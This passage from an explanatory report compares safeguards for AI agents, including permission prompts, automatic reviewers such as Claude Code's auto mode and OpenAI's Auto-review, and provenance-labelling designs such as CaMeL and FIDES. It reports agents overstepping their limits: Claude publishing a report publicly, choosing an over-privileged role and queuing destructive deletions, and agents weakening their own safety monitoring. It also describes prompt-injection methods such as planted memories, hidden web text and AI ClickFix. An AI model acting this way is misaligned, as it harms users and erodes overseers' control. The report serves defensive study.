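Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the decline that Vance and colleagues had measured with Android permissions. But people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

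The main weakness of the study is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. They couldn't lose a file or a customer through a wrong click, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful.

The commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch. Each was clearly dangerous and, because only the text of the prompt had changed, may have had little to do with the task. A command that looks like a sensible next step would be harder to catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

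### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

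These people had real work at stake, so the main objection to the tester study doesn't apply to them. But they chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed from the rest in experience or tasks.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. This would be true whenever auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. Nothing suggests that they were, but it can't be ruled out from the published figures.

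### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real programming sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but failed to catch about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

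Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times against several models. A successful attack would have resulted in harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
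| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode contributed little to the zero result, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even with the checks turned off. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which cut successful attacks by about 70%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

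Independent researchers had reached a much less favourable result in the spring. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The table compares their result with Anthropic's.

| Tester | Material | Dangerous actions missed |
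|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 52 real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | 17% |
| Anthropic, first version | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 253 actions taken on ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Anthropic, August | One clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research, after the fixes | Invented attacks in real sessions | 7% |

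The results differ so much mainly because the tests differ. The classifier is good at detecting obvious attacks but much worse at determining what a vague request authorises. In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Ji and colleagues also found that 36.8% of the actions never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a file in the project folder. Anthropic has since changed auto mode substantially, so the 81% is out of date. But people who aren't programmers often make vague requests, such as "tidy up the old invoices", which could mean moving them or deleting them.

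### What a reviewer cannot see

The programmer Simon Willison, who has written about prompt injection for years, responded to Anthropic's August announcement the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He agrees that automatic review is better than asking people to approve each action, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

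Willison's best objection is that a routine-looking command can run a malicious tool. In his example, a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files with a certain tool before running the tests, and the tool sends all the data it can find to a criminal. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this, because the classifier checks only the command.

Anthropic's figures support the claim that auto mode is better than a typical person at refusing obviously dangerous commands, and the Trajectory Labs test suggests that planted text seldom sways the newest Claude models. By default, auto mode also blocks commands that download and run code, so it might catch Willison's example. But it lets an agent install packages that the project already lists, and a malicious project can list a malicious package.

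In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack with 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced the classifier with their own system, which runs each command in a sealed-off environment, reports the command's effects to a reviewing model, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%, and the new system blocked only 2% of the harmless twins.

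The 62.7% is not auto mode's normal failure rate. The researchers designed the tasks to hide the harm, and they used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. But a better classifier would face the same difficulty, because nothing in the command distinguishes the two versions of the tool. Running the command first also has limits. The test can't undo an email or an upload, so the researchers cut off the network. And a malicious tool could do nothing harmful until it detects that the test is over.

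In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic responded by pointing to isolation by the operating system and control of network access. Willison similarly prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic's documentation also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations.

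### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review, the optional reviewer in Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons as Anthropic. Users tired of prompts were either switching to Full Access, which removes the restrictions, or approving commands they didn't understand.

The main difference is that Auto-review considers only requests to go outside Codex's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

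In OpenAI's tests on invented cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included injections that deleted or altered data, the refusal rate for injections fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered many of the additional misses too minor to matter. OpenAI's testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands, and the company warns against treating it as a guarantee of security.

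The two companies also made opposite choices about what the reviewer sees. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, its reviewer normally gets relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. It could check the address on the bookkeeper's invoice, which Anthropic's classifier can't, but it would also read any instructions hidden there. OpenAI relies on the reviewer to recognise such instructions, whereas Anthropic tries to keep them from reaching its classifier.

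Auto-review does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones. If the bookkeeper's only copy of her accounts is in the sandbox, the agent can overwrite it without review.

Both products are more open than the hidden review that Michael and Roesner found in Claude's chatbot, because users can see which mode is on and look up recent refusals. Codex also lets a user approve a refused action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can still reject it.

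### Predicting what the user would say

Auto mode and Auto-review apply much the same policy to everyone unless someone customises it. A program could instead learn what each person usually allows and answer prompts accordingly. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with requests to share personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants saw requests such as booking a trip and chose whether the assistant could share each piece of information always, once, not this time or never.

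The researchers then built a system that predicted these choices from a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. When it answered only the roughly 26% of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but people would have had to decide the rest themselves.

Without any of a person's earlier answers, the system was only 66.9% accurate. People had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a program that always approved sharing would have been right 69% of the time. The system is therefore no use to a new user until it has some of their answers. The test was also easier than real life, because it left out every answer of "just this once" or "not this time".

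The system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. These errors matter more than the average because nobody can take back a passport number once the agent has sent it, while an unwanted refusal only delays the user for a moment.

A program that accurately predicts users' decisions can also reproduce their mistakes. Participants often agreed to share information that the task didn't need, and they did so about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary. In Anthropic's study, 86.4% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and a program that predicted their answers perfectly would have approved it just as often. Prediction is better suited to questions of taste, such as whether a travel site may see someone's hotel preferences, because the user's own answer is the right one.

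## Tracking which content came from outside

Office's 2022 block depended on where a file came from, not on what its macros would do. An AI agent could follow a similar rule and act freely only on text its user wrote. A reviewer's ability to recognise dangerous actions would then matter less, but the agent would need a reliable record of where each piece of text came from (its provenance).

### How text loses its origin

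Windows keeps the Mark of the Web separate from a document's contents, so Office can check it before running anything. An agent's software can also initially identify the source of each text, because it fetched the email or web page itself. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, as Willison notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The output doesn't show which part of the input produced it, so if a model reads the bookkeeper's request and a stranger's email and then makes a tool call, the software can't determine which one prompted the call.

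Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three examples of how an origin gets lost, each based on a real agent framework:

- **Rewriting.** Hidden text on a web page told a research agent to put a confidential patient note in its report, reworded in "polished analyst language". No exact phrase survived for a filter to match.
- **Influence.** A planted search result claimed that the agent had to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent switched to a different tool and sent them.
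- **Memory.** An agent saved a confidential forecast from a document. Three days later, in a new session, it put the forecast in a report, and the record of where it came from had disappeared with the first session.

Memory is probably the most worrying of these for someone like the bookkeeper. Suppose her assistant reads an email announcing a supplier's new bank account and saves the number as a note. A month later, when she asks it to pay the supplier, the note looks like something she told it herself. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that researchers used planted memories as part of an attack on Copilot. Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability.

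Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that uses an agent's logs to trace where content came from. It compares meanings instead of exact words, records where memories came from, and tests whether the agent would still have acted without the suspicious text. On their own set of 400 scenarios, it scored 0.928 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while a system modelled on FIDES, a labelling design from Microsoft, scored 0.522. But NeuroTaint works after the agent has acted, so it can report a leak but not prevent one.

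### CaMeL: making the plan first

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted content away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's dual LLM pattern. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes that pattern as pairing a privileged model, which plans the actions but never sees untrusted content, with a quarantined model, which reads that content but can't use any tools.

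Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to send this morning's invoice to her accountant. With CaMeL, this would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only her request. It writes a short program to find the email, take out the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the invoice there. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), these programs use a restricted form of Python.
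2. Ordinary software runs the program. If a step needs a detail from the email, such as the invoice number, the quarantined model extracts it. The privileged model can refer to the detail by a variable name but never sees it.
3. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data in the call came from and whether the rules allow that use.

A hidden line in the invoice can't add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the email. It could still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong invoice number, so the checks in step 3 are still needed.

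The drawback is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the bookkeeper says "do what the accountant asks in her email", the assistant has to read the email to know what the task is. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) counts such tasks in AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated applications. The share of tasks whose right steps depended on what the agent found was 5% for office tasks and 10% for travel tasks, but about 43% for banking and Slack tasks.

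Costa and colleagues also tested an agent stricter than CaMeL. It hid all untrusted data from its model and had no second model to read that data. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 38% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the application.

CaMeL also gives users little say. Michael and Roesner point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that its security policy is part of its architecture, and that nobody has yet extended it to handle permissions for individual users.

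Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes a second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, that can veto the browser agent's actions. This model receives a description of each proposed action but no web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. The model that plans the actions still reads web pages, so the second model is a form of automatic review.

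### FIDES: labelling the data

FIDES lets an agent change its plan as it reads, but keeps track of what it has read by giving every piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people on every list may read it. The agent's context, meaning everything its main model has read so far, has the same two labels.

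Before each tool call, ordinary code applies rules such as these:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Since code makes the decision, clever wording in an email can't change it. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant to deal with the morning's emails, and one from an unknown sender reads, "Please forward me your customer list."

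1. The context starts as trusted, because it contains only her request.
2. The mail tool fetches the email. The software labels the text untrusted and lists the sender and the bookkeeper as its readers.
3. Showing this text to the main model would make the context untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The main model still needs to know what the sender wants. It has a quarantined model read the email and choose from a fixed list, such as "meeting request", "file request" or "other".
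5. The answer is "file request". It is untrusted too, but a choice from a short list has no room for a hidden instruction, so the rules may let the main model see it and continue.
6. The main model finds the customer list, which only the bookkeeper and her colleagues may read, and proposes to email it to the sender.
7. The software blocks the email because the sender isn't one of the list's permitted readers. The rules can also require a trusted source for the recipient's address, and this one came from a stranger's email. The assistant then either stops or asks the bookkeeper.

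The result could be different if she had written, "Send our price list to the person who emailed this morning," because the decision to send the file would then come from her. Costa and colleagues note that a system can drop the rule about permitted readers when the context is trusted, assuming that the user means to share the data. Under that exception, the software would allow the email unless it also required the address to come from a trusted source. A reviewer that looked only at the tool call would see much the same thing in both cases, a file going to a stranger.

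Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent, after the researchers excluded cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
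|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four applications, the checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably handle the hidden variables better.

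The complete success against attacks depended on good labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, but a real email program would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks would appear. Labels also don't give an agent good judgement. In one test, the user had asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It changed the password because one payment was large, without reading its description. This broke no rule, because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

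### Limiting which sites an agent can use

A website's address is the simplest record of where a browser agent's content came from. Browsers already use addresses in the same-origin policy, which keeps a script on one site from reading data on another. An agent can accidentally bypass this policy, because what it reads on one site stays in its context and it can type that into the next.

Parker describes how Chrome limits its agent to certain sites for each task. A separate check, which receives no web content, determines which sites are relevant. The agent may read some of these sites and may click and type on others. Chrome hides from the agent any frames that belong to unrelated sites, such as advertisements. It also allows the model to write only known public web addresses, since an address can carry stolen data, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot.

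This was the full design in December 2025, but the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still describes limiting agents to relevant sites as part of Chrome's security. Neither Google post gives figures for attacks stopped or tasks interrupted.

According to Microsoft (2025), the agent in the October 2025 preview of its Edge browser could initially use only a curated list of sites by default, plus any that the user approved. Under a stricter setting, the user had to approve every site. Microsoft's current help page describes blocklists for high-risk sites, such as gambling sites, and settings for controlling access to individual sites.

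Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's filter for dangerous websites, doubts that a list of good sites can solve the problem. He writes in text/plain that the closest thing his team has to one is a list of high-traffic sites, and that even reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and other text from strangers. For example, a customer review on an honest shop's site may contain a prompt injection.

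*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPGuard, which labels data with the site it came from. SOPGuard asks the user before the agent enters data from one site into another. In the researchers' own tests, it stopped every unauthorised transfer, slowed the browser by 2% to 6%, and made no significant difference to how many tasks the agent completed.

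Zverev and colleagues argue that rules about whole sites are too weak because an attack can stay within one site, for example by getting the agent to post private account details in a public comment. They argue that such rules are also too strict, because ordinary tasks often cross sites. Someone comparing laptops from several shops in a note-taking app would have to approve the transfers.

Their own system, SPIDES, applies FIDES's method to parts of a web page. The site's owner adds labels to the page's code, which can mark a review as untrusted or a card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees placeholders instead of any content that would change the labels on its context.

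The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites they had built, with 56 ordinary tasks, 56 attacks and five leading models. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker could dictate a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM, which hides text that site owners have marked as written by users.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
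|---|---|---|
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1%, depending on the model |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model, once both had to meet the same security standard with at most eight approvals |

SOPGuard's poor score here doesn't contradict its perfect score in its own tests, which covered only transfers between sites. SPIDES benefited from complete and correct labels, which the researchers had put on every page themselves. On the real web, thousands of site owners would have to add these labels, and until they did, SPIDES would have few to use.

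### Labels in actual products

In an April 2026 survey of 21 production systems, Wang and colleagues found none that used trust labels, although eight of the research papers they reviewed had proposed them. They attribute this to the burden on users, who would have to think about where data came from in far more detail than usual.

Michael and Roesner found that in systems with labels, users often label only their own request, if anything. This explains why companies don't ask users to label content, but the developer of a mail tool can label incoming email without the user knowing.

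The developers' burden is probably a better explanation. Every tool an agent uses has to supply labels, and tools come from many companies. Many agents connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. In March 2026, the standard's blog still listed GitHub and OpenAI's proposal for trust and sensitivity labels as a draft (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Labels also take time to process. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods slow agents substantially, which makes them less practical where users expect a quick response. A company would also not want a drop in completed tasks like the one Costa and colleagues found.

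Labels began to reach products soon after the survey. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents, as an experimental feature that developers have to turn on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, and in the server that connects agents to GitHub. All of these are for programmers, so people who use an ordinary mail assistant don't benefit yet.

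GitHub labels files and messages from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. This stops a stranger's message in a public project from making an agent publish private code. But if an employee copies a customer's bug report into a private project, any instructions hidden in it become trusted.

### Missing labels and labels on everything

When outside text is copied into a trusted place, the software stops treating it as coming from outside, as happened in 2022 with spreadsheets put in .iso files. Saving the text to an agent's memory can have the same effect, unless the agent also saves a label showing where it came from. No warning appears when a label is lost, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

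A label can also spread too far. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent is answering emails. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, is asking about sales. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, because only Alex is on both emails' lists of permitted readers. This correctly stops the agent from sending Marco the figures, but it also stops the agent from thanking Priya without Alex's approval. After an agent has read separate emails from ten people, it can't reply to any of them on its own, unless it keeps the emails hidden from its main model as FIDES does.

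Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They simulated groups of agents that pass work to one another, without using language models, and measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or happened after an agent had been exposed to some.

Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because fewer messages passed through other agents on the way. Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, but it creates more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents helped too, but no arrangement stopped the spread. The simulation counts labelled calls, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail.

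Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. FIDES does this in a limited way, with a fixed list of answers that lets the main model use one small fact from an untrusted email. A free-text summary would be more useful, but it could carry an attacker's instructions.

Users notice immediately when too much content is labeled, much as they noticed when Office blocked files from their own servers. In Agent Framework, a developer can have each blocked action ask the user for permission. If labels spread too far, that setting brings back the frequent prompts that automatic review was meant to replace, and users will probably approve most of them out of habit.

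The number of prompts also depends on how the software treats unlabelled data. Agent Framework currently treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and SPIDES does the same for unlabelled parts of a trusted site. Office likewise let users enable macros with one click in files without a mark. Microsoft has asked developers whether Agent Framework should treat unlabelled tools as untrusted instead. The change would prevent attackers from exploiting a tool that somebody forgot to label, but the agent would block more ordinary work until developers labelled the rest of their tools.

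## Which lessons hold for agents and where the comparison fails

Office could block macros in files from the internet because few people needed those macros. But an agent that ignored all outside text would be nearly useless, because tasks such as sorting an inbox or comparing prices require it to read strangers' emails and web pages.

### How agents differ from macros

An agent often has to change what it does in response to outside text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a bug report. The report depends on a second one, so the agent summarises both, which is probably what the user wanted. Outside text has changed the task, as it does in a prompt injection. Whether the change is welcome depends on where the text came from and how much it altered. Office only had to detect code,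 but an agent's software would have to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence.

A macro's behaviour is also set by its code, so an administrator can read it, approve it and expect the same behaviour tomorrow. Agents interpret requests, and can do harm with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes three such cases among its own staff. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone needed read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. In the third, Claude queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of processors. Automatic review caught all three, but a record of provenance probably wouldn't have, because Claude was working on its own user's request.

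The developer of an ordinary program can list in advance the permissions it needs. The permissions an agent needs change with each request. For example, an agent needs permission to write if it is asked to comment on a bug report, but only permission to read if it is asked to summarise one. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to predict the right permissions from a vague request.

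*We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, points out that computer scientists already knew how to build secure operating systems in 1995. Microsoft's difficulty was moving its customers to one without breaking their programs. By contrast, nobody yet knows how to build an equally secure general-purpose agent, and designs such as CaMeL and FIDES gain security by restricting what the agent can do.

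Agent vendors have a clear advantage in how fast they can change defaults. Anthropic began changing Claude Code's default a week after announcing the change, while Microsoft's macro block took 11 months to reach the slowest update channel. A vendor that runs its agent centrally can correct a bad default before many criminals have learned to exploit it, but it can also loosen a good one just as fast, as Microsoft did when it withdrew the macro block in mid-2022.

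### One-click prompts fail when they repeat

For 12 years, the "Enable Content" button let people run a stranger's macro with one click, and many clicked it out of habit. Agents show permission prompts far more often than Office did, and Anthropic's testers grew less careful as they saw more of them. Among Claude Code's users, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

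Macro prompts required people to judge code, which not every prompt does. An office worker who can't tell whether a macro is safe can probably tell whether her firm owes money to a company she has never heard of. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, and short notices in Outlook protected employees from fake phishing emails. So the macro history is evidence against frequent prompts about technical details, but it is little evidence against an occasional prompt about something the user understands.

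In the Android experiment, though, even a few prompts a day became less effective over time, so a prompt shouldn't be the only protection against a serious loss.

### An optional protection misses the people who need it most

Outlook's June 2000 update protected only people who downloaded it, and the 2016 macro block protected only companies whose administrators turned it on. Christodorescu and colleagues call the general principle "secure by default". A new system should be secure without any changes by its user, because most users never make any.

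Many early users of agents are programmers, who do change settings, but judging by the figures from Claude Code, they seem to do so mostly to remove protection.

Security staff don't reliably choose the stricter option either. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicit limits on an agent's actions as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen option. If professionals don't prioritize these limits, people at home are unlikely to set them.

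The Frontier Model Forum notes that some users are more skilled and more willing to take risks than others. That is a good reason to let those users loosen their settings, but not to make looser settings the default for everyone. Of the six lessons, this one needs the least adjustment for agents.

### A block needs a workable exception for legitimate use

Microsoft withdrew its macro block after it had disabled macros in files from people's own office servers. Restrictions on agents already block legitimate work too. A Claude Code user who leaves auto mode to send code to an outside partner gives up automatic review of everything else the agent does in the meantime. A better exception would cover only one file and one destination.

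However, the exceptions that worked for Office may not work for agents. The extra steps for unblocking a macro put some people off, but an agent can carry out ten steps as easily as one. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack called "AI ClickFix", in which a web page got an agent to click a button that copied a command, then open a terminal and paste the command in. Criminals use the same trick on people, but a person may get suspicious halfway through and an agent won't.

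Overriding a block must require a step the agent cannot perform, such as confirming the action on the user's phone. Adding steps the agent can perform only inconveniences the user.

### Guarded content must not be able to change the setting

The Melissa virus turned off Word's macro warning as soon as it ran. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a programming agent with much the same flaw. Planted instructions could make it edit its own settings file so that it ran more commands without approval. Agents can also weaken safeguards without an attacker. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission.

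An agent's memory is hard to lock down because people want the agent to adapt to them. The agent has to remember their preferences and follow their standing instructions, which shape its behaviour as much as any setting. In an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, instructions planted in its memory made it send the user's later conversations to the attacker. But if the vendor locked the memory completely, the agent would have to relearn the user's preferences and instructions each day.

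A vendor can separate preferences from permissions. An assistant may learn that its owner likes short replies, but nothing in its memory should give it the right to spend money. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend that the agent suggest each memory to the user instead of saving it automatically, and that permissions be kept in settings files the agent cannot alter. Ordinary code can enforce that restriction on the files, as NemoClaw already does, so applying this lesson doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

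### Attackers move to the next open route

After the lockdown of Office macros, criminals tried disk images, then OneNote files, then links and commands that victims ran themselves. Data can also leave an agent by many routes. Claude Code used to ask before running many of the commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running a simple network test. Christodorescu and colleagues report that attackers could plant instructions that used this test to leak passwords and keys.

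Attackers can also switch methods more easily against agents. A criminal who gave up macros had to learn a new file format and persuade victims to take more steps. Against an agent, an attacker may need only a new sentence, and Second Thoughts warns that attackers can use machine learning to generate the variations. A filter that looks for malicious wording will therefore always lag behind the attacks.

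It is better to restrict what an agent can send out. A stranger can phrase an instruction in countless ways, but money and files can leave by far fewer routes, and a vendor can list most of them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends thinking in terms of the "lethal trifecta", Simon Willison's name for three abilities that are dangerous together: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although it doesn't stop an agent from deleting things.

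### Strict defaults arrive only after an outbreak

Microsoft added an extra step for opening attachments after Melissa and ExploreZip, and blocked attachments after ILOVEYOU. But its 2022 macro block followed years of ordinary crime rather than a single outbreak, so even the history of Office only partly supports the claim that major outbreaks lead to stricter defaults.

Agent vendors have sometimes acted earlier than Microsoft did with macros. Google limited the sites that Chrome's agent could use in its first version. Apple announced stricter control of Full Disk Access after a dispute over one journalist's messages. In 2025, Second Thoughts reported almost no known attacks on agents outside researchers' tests, and compared this grace period with the 10 to 15 years between the first personal computers and serious viruses.

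A quiet period also makes it easier to delay restrictions. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The harm may also never add up to an outbreak. When an agent gives out one seller's address or deletes one firm's database, each incident is separate, and none is large enough to force a vendor to act, as ILOVEYOU did.

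### What could make vendors act sooner

Business customers are mostly pushing towards looser permissions. In the survey Zorz reports, 70% of organisations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three quarters had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. In about a quarter of organisations, an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have. Consumers have even less information to go on than these companies do.

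Customers can also favour a safer default if it saves them trouble. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of permission prompts that they were bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful without being disruptive.

Competition can push vendors toward weaker or stronger protections. An agent that interrupts its user less looks better in a demonstration, and a similar concern delayed Outlook's protections. But Anthropic published a test in which OpenAI's agent did worse against prompt injection, so at least one vendor thinks security helps sell agents. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that auto mode's reviewer uses, which removed one reason to switch it off.

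Liability is about to become a stronger pressure in Europe. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, though a substantial update may bring them under the new ones. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the directive treats software and AI as products under strict liability, so a claimant needn't prove the maker was careless. Failing to meet cybersecurity requirements can count as a defect, and a company can't exclude this liability by contract.

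A claimant must still connect the loss to a defect, which is hard if nobody can reconstruct what the agent did. In Zorz's survey, only 49% of organisations could see and audit every action their agents took.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, where applicable, to sell their products with a secure default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer on a tailor-made product. They must also protect the configuration against changes the user hasn't authorised. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

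No agent has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's secure-default requirement yet, because the Act's main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

Some agents won't have to meet it later either. The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 covers software that people install, but not software that they only access through a browser. The table shows how these rules apply to agents, based on summaries by two law firms, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

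| Kind of agent | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Desktop agent, phone app or browser extension | In scope |
| The vendor's remote computers behind such an app | In scope, if the app needs them for one of its functions |
| Agent that people use only through a website | Out of scope, unless it supports a product that is in scope |
| Free open-source agent | Mostly out of scope, unless the supplier charges for it or makes money from it in certain other ways |

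The Act could therefore cover an assistant offered as a desktop app but not the same assistant offered as a website. Programs like OpenClaw might be exempt from the main duties because they are free. The Act lists browsers as "important" products, which face stricter checks, but it does not list AI agents as such.

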